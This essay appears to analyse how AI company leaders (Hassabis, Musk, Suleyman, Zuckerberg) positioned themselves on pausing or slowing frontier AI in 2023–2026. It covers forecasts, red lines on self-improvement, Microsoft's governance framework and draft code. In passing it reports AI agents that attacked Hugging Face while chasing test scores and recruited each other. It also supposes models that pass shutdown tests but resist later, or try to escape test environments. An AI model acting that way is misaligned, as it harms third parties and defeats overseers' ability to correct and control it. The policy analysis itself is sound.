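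This is some evidence that rivals respond when one of them shows willingness. But people could easily support testing models without supporting a slowdown. Palihapitiya, for example, attacked Amodei's essay on pacing two months later.

### Who at Google could stop

On 12 September Hassabis endorsed that essay, adding that "the direction is correct for meeting this critical moment", as Berkowitz reported. This went slightly beyond his Davos position, because Amodei wanted every company to accept embedded evaluators without waiting for a worldwide agreement. Altman promised that day to accept them, but Hassabis did not promise in his post that Google would.

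By then Hassabis may not have had the authority to decide on a pause. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over Gemini in August, reports to Sundar Pichai, so the decision would probably be Pichai's. In 2023 Pichai had also raised the condition that others slow down too, but he didn't share Hassabis's enthusiasm for meeting it.

In August 2026 Pichai was more concerned with catching up. Nolan reports that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late. He also reports that Google had lost Noam Shazeer, a leader of Gemini, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Pichai told staff that Google had the talent, computing power and distribution to compete. Alphabet's shares fell about 5% on the news that Hassabis was stepping back.

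A company in that position has little reason to stop first. It might not even want a joint pause, which would keep it behind its rivals unless the agreement let everyone catch up with the leaders. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, announced his departure at the same time as the reorganisation. He told the *New York Times* that being outside a public company gave his new team room to make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest. Pausing Gemini would be such a decision, and by Dean's reasoning Pichai has less room to make it because he runs a public company.

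### How near is "near"?

Hassabis's forecasts have changed a lot since he first described a pause. The June and October figures come from 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese report on his *Wall Street Journal* interview.

| When Hassabis spoke | How far away he thought AGI was | Years this implies |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | A decade or two | 2032 to 2042 |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031 to 2036 |
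| June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take one | 2029 to 2031, give or take one |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028 to 2029 |

The table somewhat exaggerates how much his estimate changed during 2026, because in January he also stood by an earlier estimate of a 50% chance by the end of the decade. But all his revisions in 2026 moved the date closer, and he told the *Journal* that he was still revising it in that direction.

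Shane Legg's forecasts have moved less. In early 2022 he gave AGI about a 50% chance of arriving by around 2030. In November 2026 he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Minimal AGI is roughly a system that can do the mental tasks people can typically do. Hassabis defines AGI more strictly, as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. Legg could therefore consider AGI near a good deal sooner than Hassabis would, even if they agreed about how fast the technology was improving.

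By either man's forecast, the time Hassabis described in 2022 seems to have come. If AGI is two or three years away, any definition of "near" that excludes the present would seem to leave mathematicians too little time to study the systems. If Hassabis's standards body opened at the end of 2026 and ran voluntary tests for a year, the tests would become compulsory at about the start of 2028. Legg thinks Minimal AGI will more likely than not exist by then, and Hassabis's own earliest date for AGI would be about ten months away.

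If he waits for his signs to appear, he risks having no time left for the pause. Arguably they have not clearly appeared yet, and one or two missing ingredients could still delay AGI by years. But forecasts of AGI have often been wrong, and it could also arrive sooner than expected.

Hassabis came close to accepting this in his July essay. He was confident that people could deal with the technical risks if they gave themselves enough "time and space", but wrote that "as a field and as a wider society, we aren't doing that". A month earlier, he had worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading labs and called for "smart regulation" that could keep up with the technology (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

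In October he sounded warier of regulation. According to 澎湃新闻, he told the *Journal* that rushing to legislate before people understand the technology well enough would almost certainly produce the wrong rules, which are worse than none. This fits his plan for a body that starts with voluntary tests, and a bad law could do harm. But he had written in July that AI was advancing faster than people's understanding of it. If that continues, governments that wait to understand AI may still be waiting when AGI arrives, and without them he is unlikely to get the worldwide agreement he set as a condition for a pause.

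## Elon Musk: calling for a pause while building a rival company

Elon Musk signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, a more direct request than Hassabis ever made. He had registered his own AI company earlier that month. He has since said that he would have liked everyone to stop but never expected them to, so he joined the race.

### The order of events in 2023

- **9 March:** Musk registers X.AI in Nevada, with himself as the only director, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*.
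- **29 March:** Kahn reports that Musk has signed the letter.
- **Mid-April:** Business Insider reports that Musk has bought about 10,000 GPUs, the chips used to train most AI models, for a project at Twitter, which he owns. The Nevada filing comes to light on 14 April.
- **12 July:** Musk launches the company publicly as xAI.
- **Early November:** xAI releases its first model, Grok.

eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* correctly reports that Musk founded the company before he signed the letter. Some accounts reverse the order, including an MIT Technology Review article, which AIPressRoom republished, that describes Musk as signing the letter "only to set up a new AI company".

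Registering a company takes little effort and doesn't prove that Musk had decided to compete. But Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly bought thousands of GPUs for a Twitter AI project* says that Twitter had also hired two former DeepMind researchers more than a month before the news about the chips, and so before the letter too. Nobody seems to have reported exactly when Musk bought the chips. When an interviewer asked him about them, he replied that "everyone and their dog" was buying GPUs.

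### How Musk explained the signature

Musk explained at the VivaTech conference in France on 16 June that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" but had wanted to recommend one "for the record" (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*).

On the day he launched xAI, Musk discussed AI with two members of Congress, Ro Khanna and Mike Gallagher, on Twitter's live audio service. NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China* quotes him as saying he would pause "really advanced AI" if he could. "It doesn't seem like that is realistic," he added, so he had decided to "grow an AI in a good way".

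But two days later he called xAI "definitely in competition" with OpenAI (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’*). Fortune (2023) reported that he didn't want to be left on the sidelines of the AI race.

When xAI released Grok in November, a user on X pointed out that Musk had signed the letter months earlier. Musk replied that he had known signing it was "futile" and had just wanted to be "on record as recommending a pause", according to Benzinga.

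These explanations are consistent with each other, and Musk gave the first before he launched xAI. But they make his signature less significant than it appeared in March. Gary Marcus had also signed without expecting a pause, but he was not about to compete with OpenAI.

Musk said little about why a pause was unrealistic. Many people who thought it was unrealistic pointed to China, but he told the two congressmen that the Chinese government would be open to working on an international framework for AI. "No government wants to find itself unseated by a digital superintelligence," he said. Gallagher doubted that this would slow China down. If Musk was right, one of the main obstacles to a pause was smaller than most people believed, and he had good reason to keep pressing for one.

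Musk did not press for a pause that evening. He suggested that policymakers spend a few years learning about AI before moving on to oversight, whereas the letter he had signed called for governments to act much sooner. He also predicted superintelligence within five or six years.

Musk's case for joining the race depended on xAI's models being safer than other companies' models, since an extra competitor would otherwise just add to the competitive pressure. He wanted an AI that was "maximally curious, maximally truth-seeking", and thought it would be "pro-humanity" because a world with people is more interesting than one without them. This is a weak basis for safety, because an AI could find people interesting and still harm them, as biologists often do with the mice they study.

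### Did he want time to catch up?

Digital Trends reported that by April 2023 some people were wondering whether Musk had signed the letter partly to slow his rivals while he caught up. Parr, who writes the newsletter *The AI Analyst*, argued that the letter was clearly aimed at OpenAI, the only company with a model as powerful as GPT-4, and that Musk, its most prominent signatory, was working on a competitor.

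The letter's terms would have suited a late entrant. During the pause, a company without a model could have hired researchers, bought chips and trained models up to GPT-4's level, while OpenAI could not have trained a more powerful one. The pause would not have held back Musk's company, so his signature is weak evidence that he was willing to give anything up.

A six-month pause would not have gained Musk much either. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 more than six months before releasing it in March 2023, and Grok was still weaker than GPT-4 when it appeared in November, so xAI was well over a year behind. The pause would have ended before xAI released its first model.

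The other reading is that Musk wanted everyone to pause, but would rather compete than sit out while others continued. These positions are consistent, just as a shopkeeper can support a law that closes every shop on Sundays and still open on Sundays until it passes. Musk had also been worried about AI for a long time. In 2014 he compared developing it to summoning a demon, according to IT之家's *马斯克：值得承担致命AI风险，AI最有可能带来全民富足* (2026). In March 2018, when he had no AI company to promote, he called it far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He may have signed because he feared both AI and OpenAI's lead.

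Musk's private messages from March 2023 would be the most direct evidence of his motives. His critics are right if he described the letter as a way to gain on OpenAI, and probably wrong if he planned to hold X.AI back during a pause.

Musk seems to have made no public promise to keep X.AI's models below GPT-4's level until the shared safety protocols existed, and the public learned of the company from a filing. He could have announced the company and made that promise when he signed the letter. He would have given up little, because he was so far behind, and he would have answered the charge in advance.

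Musk was also freer to make such a promise than the leaders he wanted to stop. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, argued in the article on AIPressRoom that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could not pause alone because competitors would overtake their companies and someone less cautious would replace them. Musk, by contrast, was his new company's only director in March 2023 and had no AI customers to lose.

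On the other hand, the best evidence in Musk's favour from 2023 is that by June he was telling audiences he had never expected a pause to happen. Someone who wanted a pause in order to catch up would presumably have campaigned hardest for it while he was furthest behind.

A better test is whether he still wanted a pause once his own company had something to lose from it.

### How quickly xAI grew

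xAI built its first large data centre, Colossus, in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. Musk said that the company had installed 100,000 Nvidia chips there in 122 days. That is ten times the number he had reportedly bought in April 2023. In 2025 the company expanded across the state line into Mississippi, and it made an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion.

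SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026. At a staff meeting that SpaceX made public on 12 August, Musk said the company had the world's largest computer cluster for training AI. He planned to increase its AI computing capacity tenfold, to 10 gigawatts, by the end of 2027, according to *马斯克内部放话：5年内AI将占SpaceX价值99%* (AI普瑞斯, 2026).

This implies that SpaceX already had about one gigawatt.

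Not all of this capacity trains Grok. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of the first Colossus site, so Musk now supplies computing power to one of his main competitors. New data centres are therefore an imperfect measure of how fast he is developing his own models, but he was developing those quickly too. At the August meeting he said that Grok 4.6 would come out a week later and that Grok 4.7 would be a bigger improvement.

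Musk tried to build more computing capacity than anyone else. This gave his rivals a stronger reason to expand, which made the pause he had recommended in 2023 less likely. A reluctant competitor could have tried to stay close behind the leaders instead, which would have given him some influence over the technology without setting the pace.

### From pressing pause to enjoying the ride

Musk's estimate of the danger seems to have changed less than his attitude to stopping. In June 2023 he already thought AI would most likely turn out well, and said he would want to be alive to see an AI apocalypse if one happened. In March 2025 he still put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%. When xAI introduced Grok 4 that July, he again said that AI would "most likely" be good and that he would like to be there even if it was not (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately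 proves bad for humanity*).

A year later, Minton Beddoes of *The Economist* pressed Musk about the competition from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (The News International, 2026) quotes him as saying, "It just seems like all roads lead to acceleration of AI." He added that one could be sad about it "or join the club". When she asked whether he now thought the rise of AI was inevitable, he said his philosophy was to enjoy the ride, according to IT之家.

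This matched his explanation in 2023. But IT之家 reported that he also sometimes thought people probably shouldn't press a stop button even if they had one, because the most likely result of AI was abundance for everyone. In July 2023 he had said he would press pause if he could.

Someone could reasonably want to press a pause button but not a stop button. Still, the likely benefits were also Musk's reason for optimism in 2023, when he wanted a pause anyway. He didn't say what new evidence had changed his mind. The change fits the suspicion that he liked pausing more when he was behind, although he could also have come to expect larger benefits.

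Minton Beddoes asked Musk whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10% to 20% chance of exploding. He said he would, assuming he could do nothing about the risk except reduce it. But unlike a rocket passenger, who accepts the danger for himself, a company that builds superintelligence also imposes the danger on everyone else.

Musk had already talked with Hassabis about safety, and in the interview he suggested that the heads of the leading AI companies hold regular calls, perhaps every week or two. He also wanted rivals to have a week or two to examine each other's models before release, because he thought government officials lacked the technical knowledge to judge them, according to 华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news site.

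Competitors have the skills to find faults in each other's models and a commercial reason to look for them. But they would also have a reason to exaggerate those faults, or to be lenient in the hope of the same treatment. This review would delay releases without slowing training.

Musk gave the interview the day before OpenAI revealed its role in the attack on Hugging Face. The news did not obviously make him more cautious. At the August staff meeting he called on SpaceX to win at AI, according to a translation of his speech (瓦砾村夫, 2026, *马斯克最新SpaceX讲话全文*).

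Later that month he spoke to employees of Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools that SpaceX had bought for $60 billion. He told them that AI would inevitably become impossible to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before other companies did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, objected that if nobody can control AI, it makes no difference who builds it first.

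Musk had offered an answer at the staff meeting, where he compared AI to a gifted child whose parents cannot control it forever but can give it good values. He said this was why Grok had to succeed. His position is coherent if AI keeps the values its first developer gives it, and if Musk's values are better than his rivals'. But if those values are all that will protect people once they lose control of AI, developers have good reason not to rush the work of instilling them, so Musk's argument supports a slowdown at least as well as a race.

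### "Dario is right"

Musk endorsed Amodei's essay on 12 September, less than eight weeks after the *Economist* interview. Berkowitz was wrong to write the next day that Musk "had pointedly not joined previous industry-wide calls for any kind of slowdown", since Musk was the best-known signatory of the 2023 letter, which was addressed to every AI lab. Berkowitz may have been thinking of more recent appeals, such as the employees' statement in July. Musk was returning to a weaker form of his earlier view, because Amodei wanted only a slower pace.

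The endorsement is hard to reconcile with what Musk had told his staff a month earlier. The cap on computing power that Amodei had suggested could have seriously hindered Musk's plan for a tenfold increase, but Musk's post did not mention the plan. Musk also did not promise to accept embedded evaluators, although Altman did that day.

A slowdown could have hurt Musk's businesses by holding back Grok and reducing Anthropic's need for the computers it rents from him. This would be some evidence that he was sincere if he expected the slowdown to happen, but he had endorsed the 2023 pause while believing it would not happen.

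President Trump soon rejected the idea of pacing and on 14 September called the thinking behind it a "sick conspiracy". Musk had said nothing in defence of pacing by 17 September, according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), a blog post about his three-word reply.

In early October Musk announced that SpaceXAI would be renamed SpaceXSI, following Trump's order that AI be called "super intelligence" (Constantin, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*). He also returned to an old warning that humanity might be a "biological bootloader" for machine intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Musk now suggested humanity might count as a success if it spread superintelligence beyond Earth,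 though he was still concerned about safety.

On 20 October, Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson asked him on the podcast *The Builders* how he had gone from calling for a global pause to training his own models. Musk said that AI still threatened human survival, but that no one could halt the race alone. He said the only choices were to watch or take part, and that taking part gave him some chance of steering the technology.

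Musk had said much the same in July 2023, when no other leader of a major AI company was asking to slow down. By October 2026 Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had all endorsed a slower pace, so Musk could have offered to slow down if they did.

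## Microsoft AI: named capabilities that should not be built

Musk joined the race to superintelligence because he decided that nobody could halt it. Mustafa Suleyman is taking part too, but since 2023 he has named capabilities that he thinks developers should not build. He founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Legg, later ran the start-up Inflection AI, and joined Microsoft in early 2024. His team there makes the MAI models, and Microsoft also hosts models from OpenAI and other companies.

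Unlike a limit on pace, a red line rules out some systems but lets a company build everything else as fast as it can. That suits Microsoft, which started late. In November 2025, Suleyman expected his new team to take "a good year or two" to produce frontier models, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025).

### The capabilities Suleyman named

- **7 September 2023:** In Marketplace's *It's imperative and nearly impossible to contain artificial intelligence, expert says* (2023), he starts a list of worrying capabilities with "if you explicitly design an AI to recursively self-improve". In another interview that year he suggested ruling this out, and Business Insider explained that he meant AI updating its own code without oversight.
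- **November 2025:** Suleyman (2025), in *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, an essay for Project Syndicate, argues against making "a system that can endlessly improve and run away with itself".
- **December 2025:** He warns of AI "designed inherently to self-improve, set its own goals, operate with complete autonomy", in an interview with The National (2025). He says these three capabilities "look like we couldn't control it".
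- **September 2026:** He adds the acquisition of resources. The News International's *Microsoft warns AI could become a rival ‘silicon species’* (2026) summarises his view as being that an AI able to set its own goals, earn its own money and own assets would essentially be a new species.

He gave his most detailed description in an interview that appears on Future Timeline. He worried about a model that can "go off and design its own goals" and make decisions "completely independently of human oversight". Self-improving models, he explained, are designed "to update their own code, to retrain themselves, and produce fresh weights", which are the numbers a model learns in training.

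Most of these warnings concern what people design a system to do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face don't fit them easily, because nobody designed those agents to choose a target or recruit each other. A rule against AI owning assets would also miss agents that, like these, ran their code on somebody else's servers. Suleyman's broader principle that nobody should build what they can't control covers such cases better, but it is much vaguer.

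In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he saw no evidence that developers had to slow down because of a possible runaway intelligence explosion (*Mustafa Suleyman getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*).

### Humanist superintelligence

On 6 November 2025 Microsoft announced a superintelligence team under Suleyman. Its previous contract with OpenAI had prevented it from pursuing AGI. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, an essay on Microsoft's site, Suleyman (2025) described the goal as very advanced AI that always serves people, has limited autonomy and tends to specialise in particular problems.

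Suleyman thought that any superintelligence would need both containment, meaning that people can secure and control it, and alignment, meaning that it cares enough about people not to harm them. If the system kept improving itself, every company and government would have to keep achieving both forever. He wrote that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer to how they could.

He proposed specialised systems as a way to get most of the benefits without solving that problem first. His best example was a Microsoft system for medical diagnosis, which solved 85% of a set of very hard published cases, while doctors solved about 20% at most. Such a system can be extremely useful even if it can't roam the internet, so it should be easier to contain.

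But a system that was superhuman only at AI research would also be narrow, and it would be among the most dangerous to build. Microsoft has also not kept to narrow systems. The seven models it announced in June 2026 included a general reasoning model and a coding model. In *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Suleyman (2026) promised "a rapid scale-up in our compute and capabilities" over the following year.

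When Suleyman launched Microsoft's superintelligence team, he told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". He also told Axios, "We are accelerationists," and said he wanted technology to go as fast as possible within some constraints.

### The promise to stop

In December 2025 Suleyman promised in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025) that Microsoft would stop developing any system with "the potential to run away from us". He called this "kind of a novel position in the industry". It was less novel than he thought, because Anthropic still had a pledge, since withdrawn, never to train a model without adequate safeguards.

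The promise does not depend on what rivals do. Its weakness is the word "potential", which could apply to almost any capable agent or to none, depending on who judges. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief* reports that he also called containment and alignment "red lines" for releasing superintelligent tools, a weaker commitment because it covers only release.

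Suleyman pointed to Microsoft's reputation as a careful company, telling Bloomberg (2025) that 90% of S&P 500 companies used its email, operating systems and everyday software. This is a fair reason to expect some caution, since Microsoft could lose a lot of other business if one of its agents caused a disaster.

He repeated the promise in stronger terms on 30 November 2026, the day Amodei published his second essay. "If we can't align it we should not build it," he told Axios, and added that "we should stop entirely", according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026).

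Suleyman probably means that a company should stop work on any system it finds it cannot control. This reading of "can't" falls between two others. If the word means that nobody can align such a system yet, then by Suleyman's own account in 2025 the condition was already met for superintelligence that keeps improving itself. If it means that nobody ever will, the promise is as hard to trigger as Amodei's promise to stop if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

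Microsoft has a written policy for roughly that situation. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), dated February, sets out these steps:

1. Microsoft runs benchmarks on its most advanced models during training, after each main stage of training and before deployment.
2. If a model shows frontier capabilities, assessors test it for five dangerous ones. These include "advanced autonomy", the ability to do expert-level tasks alone, including AI research, and "loss of control", the ability to prevent people from reliably directing, modifying or shutting down the model.
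3. The assessors rate each risk as low, medium, high or critical. If a risk is high or critical, Microsoft adds safeguards and tests the model again.
4. If Microsoft finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce, it will "pause development and deployment" until its safeguards are good enough.

This is a better promise than Suleyman's remarks in interviews. It has a trigger, covers development as well as release, does not require rivals to do anything and gives a condition for resuming. It also resembles the pledge Anthropic withdrew the same month. However, Microsoft decides whether it has reduced a risk enough. Its internal experts, who are independent of the team that built the model, decide when outside testers should take part. Microsoft also expects to revise the framework significantly over time.

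### Who agrees with Suleyman?

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, responded to Amodei's first essay within about a day. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that he welcomed "deliberate pacing" and insisted that superintelligence remain under human control. Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity* adds that he wanted more than a few companies to have a say in governing AI.

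Suleyman was more specific on 14 September, when he said that "coordination means disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties" (Herrera 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*). He declined to say whether Microsoft was part of any coming safety pact. He thought embedded evaluators faced several obstacles, such as finding a neutral third party and agreeing on what the evaluators would do. Disclosure would help outsiders judge whether a company had crossed a red line, but it would not by itself require the company to slow its training.

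On 18 September he told CNBC that the industry should not build something it cannot control, and that he found it surreal having to argue that models should align with human intentions. He also defended regulation and said the industry's new concern for safety was responsible, not self-interested. Four consumers filed an antitrust complaint that day alleging the opposite.

Suleyman said that he, Musk, Zuckerberg, Altman and Amodei had all come to the same view. Constantin (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*, points out that Zuckerberg had refused that week to join the coordination proposal. Microsoft had not publicly accepted it either.

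Suleyman may still have been right about Zuckerberg. Someone can think that nobody should build uncontrollable AI and still see no reason to slow down, because they think their own company's models are under control. Leaders can share this principle and disagree about whether to coordinate, so it does little to determine what any of them will do.

Suleyman's promise to stop also leaves open which systems count as uncontrollable. Two days before the CNBC interview, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he thought Anthropic's training of Claude could make AI impossible to control. He objected to building AI that shares human traits. Amodei has made his own promise to stop, but Anthropic continues to train Claude in the way Suleyman considers dangerous.

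### What the draft code asks of a model

On 14 September Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the MAI models and invited comments for six weeks. It is 37 pages long, as Revell reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). The code ranks above the policies of the businesses that deploy a model, which in turn rank above users' preferences. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, describes the main rules. An MAI model must:

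- never resist when people interrupt, override, correct or shut it down;
- never obscure the record of its actions or hide information from human auditors;
- work towards an agreed stopping condition, and not continue past it or restart without new authorisation;
- give no authority by default to anything it reads in files, on web pages or in messages from other AI systems;
- fail at its task if success would meaningfully violate the code.

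The fourth rule could have mattered in the attack on Hugging Face, because an agent following it would have treated other agents' messages as information, not instructions. The last rule is also relevant, because the attack grew out of the agents' attempts to score well on a test.

For now these are only intentions. Microsoft was not using the draft code to train its models, and planned to revise it towards the end of the year to guide development from 2027. It calls the code a north star, not a guarantee of how its models perform today. The code doesn't cover another company's model just because Microsoft uses or hosts it, so a Microsoft product could run on a model outside the code.

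#### Stopping a model and stopping a programme

The code requires AI to accept shutdown, which is different from a promise to pause development, though headlines can make it sound like one. Suppose an engineer sees an MAI agent deleting the wrong files and shuts it down. If the agent stops, the code has worked, and Microsoft can start training a more capable agent the same day without violating any of the rules above.

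Reliable shutdown might even speed up development, because a company that can stop its agents at any moment has less reason to hold them back. This would be reasonable if shutdown kept working as models improved, but it is least likely to work on the systems that worry Suleyman most, because a model with the goal of avoiding shutdown might comply in tests and resist later.

A deployed model that people could not reliably shut down would fit the framework's description of loss of control, and Microsoft would then have to fix the problem or pause development. Microsoft could train the model until it passed the shutdown test, but would have to decide whether the model had become safe or had only learned to pass the test.

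### When does AI-assisted research become self-improvement?

Self-improvement is the oldest item on Suleyman's list. It is also the hardest to apply, because AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research. The table applies his descriptions to four invented cases.

| What the AI does | Has it crossed Suleyman's line? |
|---|---|
| It writes training code, and an engineer reads every change | No |
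| It runs experiments overnight, and researchers choose which results to use | Probably not, because people still make the decisions |
| It writes, tests and adopts most changes, and researchers read a summary | Unclear; it depends on whether reading a summary counts as oversight |
| It retrains itself and replaces the old version without asking anyone | Yes |

Companies can move from the second case to the third without deciding to, because no single day's work would obviously cross the line between them. At the ratio of agent work to human work that OpenAI reported in September, each employee would have about three days of agent work to review every day, even if they did nothing else. They would have to rely on summaries, samples or other AI systems for much of the checking.

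Microsoft's own products raise a similar problem. Its Frontier Tuning service, announced in June, lets a customer's MAI model learn from records of the work that agents do for that customer. The model's weights change because of what it has done, which is part of what Suleyman meant by self-improvement. The service differs from the scenario he fears because the customer controls the training. So the line seems to depend more on how much control people keep than on whether a model improves itself.

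If he always objected only to self-improvement without oversight, two of his other statements are also consistent. In 2023 he wanted to rule out recursive self-improvement (RSI), but in November 2025 he told Axios that performance gains would come from it and that "we are also pursuing RSI, and we should". He would still need to explain how much oversight is enough, which he hasn't done in any of his descriptions. Amodei's proposed waiting period partly avoids this question, because it delays the use of a new model for research however closely people supervise it.

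Microsoft's framework comes nearer to an answer, because it counts AI research as part of advanced autonomy and has qualitative thresholds for rating that risk. These thresholds rate what a model can do, while the line on self-improvement also depends on what Microsoft lets it do. A high rating leads to more safeguards before deployment, and development stops only if those safeguards are inadequate. But a model could help train its successor long before Microsoft deployed either one.

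The draft code contains a rule that could set a clearer limit, though Microsoft wrote it for autonomous tasks in general. If the stopping condition for a research agent were the end of one training run, the agent would need new authorisation to begin the next. Outsiders could check the records to see whether a person had approved each run, but they would also need to check that nobody had approved many runs at once.

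## Meta, Nvidia and others: no industry-wide slowdown

On 18 September 2026, Suleyman counted Zuckerberg among the leaders who had come to share his view of uncontrollable AI. But on 15 September, Zuckerberg had publicly argued that AI companies did not need to slow down together. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, made a similar case at a conference in San Francisco the same day. Both men think a company should stop and fix a system it finds unsafe, but they object to slowing the whole industry.

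Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed the 2023 letter's call for a six-month pause, which other critics often called impractical. Zuckerberg went further in 2026, arguing that companies already have enough reason to be careful and so don't need to coordinate. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's current chief AI scientist, seems to disagree, having signed the employees' July statement about the pressure on companies not to slow down alone.

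### Why Zuckerberg expects companies to hold back by themselves

Zuckerberg bases his view of safety on a distrust of concentrated power. In July he called it "literally impossible to have a single benevolent superintelligence" that is aligned with everyone at once (Knapp, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI*). A month later, in *The Future is for Everyone*, he proposed giving superintelligence to everybody and described "balance of power as the foundation of safety". He could not understand why people who expected AI to eliminate most jobs would "rush to build that future". These views give him a reason to dislike an agreement that lets a few leading companies decide how fast AI may improve.

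He applied this to the slowdown in a post on X on 15 September. Zuckerberg (2026) did not name Anthropic, but he was answering the proposal that Amodei had published three days before. His argument has four premises:

1. **Users reject misaligned agents.** People will avoid an agent that is "misaligned with them" or ignores their instructions.
2. **Alignment therefore wins customers.** Trust and alignment are becoming the capabilities that distinguish one product from another. "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind."
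3. **Harm is expensive.** Companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm.
4. **A company can act alone.** Meta held back Muse, its personal AI assistant, for several months to make it safer and more secure, and did not first ask its rivals to do the same.

He concluded that every lab has the responsibility, the incentive and the ability to "move at the pace required to train its models safely".

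If the premises are true, the companies don't face a prisoner's dilemma. A company that neglected safety would lose customers to one that didn't, so each company would do better by being careful, whatever its rivals did. Amodei and Altman fear instead that a careful company would fall behind. Which view is right probably depends on the danger. Users find out quickly if an agent books the wrong flight, and they can switch to another agent. But they can't find out whether a company's next model tried to break out of its test environment unless the company tells them.

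The words "with them" in the first premise also matter. In an interview on 25 September, Zuckerberg gave the example of an agent that books a restaurant. It may know that its user is pregnant or has an allergy, but it should reveal only as much of this as the booking requires, according to *扎克伯格谈Muse*, a Chinese report on the interview by 龙. Zuckerberg said that companies that train agents only to write code often neglect this discretion. He is probably right that customers will pay for it, but an agent that serves its own user perfectly can still harm somebody else.

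In the same post, Zuckerberg recommended using independent evaluators, as Meta's AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, already did "in several areas". This overlaps with the first step of Amodei's plan, though hiring evaluators for some areas gives them much less access than letting them work inside the company permanently. Zuckerberg also called for a "larger and more diverse ecosystem of evaluators". Kitson (2026), in *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*, read this as a tacit criticism of Anthropic, which critics accused of favouring evaluators with close links to it.

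His other recommendation was to commit "the significant majority of compute towards serving people" and not to race towards recursive self-improvement. He said Meta had made this commitment and other labs could do the same. This recommendation comes closest in his post to a limit on the most dangerous kind of work, and a company can adopt it alone.

However, limiting the share of computing power used for research and training does little when the total is growing fast. Forlini (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* that Meta planned $145 billion of capital spending on computing in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025. Suppose a company doubles its computing power in a year and raises the share that serves users from 40% to 60%. The share left for research and training falls from 60% to 40%, but the computing power available for them still grows by a third. According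 to 龙, Zuckerberg also disclosed in the 25 September interview that Meta was building a training cluster of about five gigawatts, and he thought that enough computing power could reach AGI by brute force.

### The delay of Muse

The Muse delay is Zuckerberg's main evidence that a company will hold back without an agreement. Meta released the assistant in early September 2026. It gives each user's agent a separate secure virtual computer, so that users' data is not pooled. A separate security module stores passwords where the agent cannot read them directly. A second agent, Sentinel, monitors the data going in and out and blocks anything that looks unusual or risky until the user approves it.

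These are useful protections, and the delay does not seem to have hurt Meta. Forlini reports that Muse quickly reached the top of Apple's App Store and led OpenAI to announce a rival product. This supports the idea that safety and commercial success can go together.

The example supports the claim only for a certain kind of safety, though. Most of these measures protect Muse's users, who will want that protection because they hand over their passwords and private messages. Sentinel might also stop an agent from attacking an outside company, but Meta was not selling that protection. Meta also lost less by delaying than it might have, because Muse was one of the first popular personal assistants and had few established rivals to take its customers.

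Zuckerberg described a delay in shipping a product and did not claim that Meta had stopped training its models. Outsiders also can't tell how many months of the delay were spent on safety and how many Meta needed anyway. Zuckerberg has called the failure of Llama 4, an earlier Meta model, the scariest moment of his AI effort, because he had thought the company was on track and it was not. Meta was recovering from that failure, so it could easily have had reasons other than safety to delay the release.

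### What Zuckerberg would pause for

In an interview on 18 September, published five days later, Zuckerberg told the technology journalist Joanna Stern, "I don’t think that we need some kind of industrywide coordination" (Stern 2026, *Exclusive Mark Zuckerberg interview*). He said that when a lab sees problems, "you just take the time that you need internally" to make sure that it is proceeding safely. Stern paraphrased this as "Every AI company can police itself."

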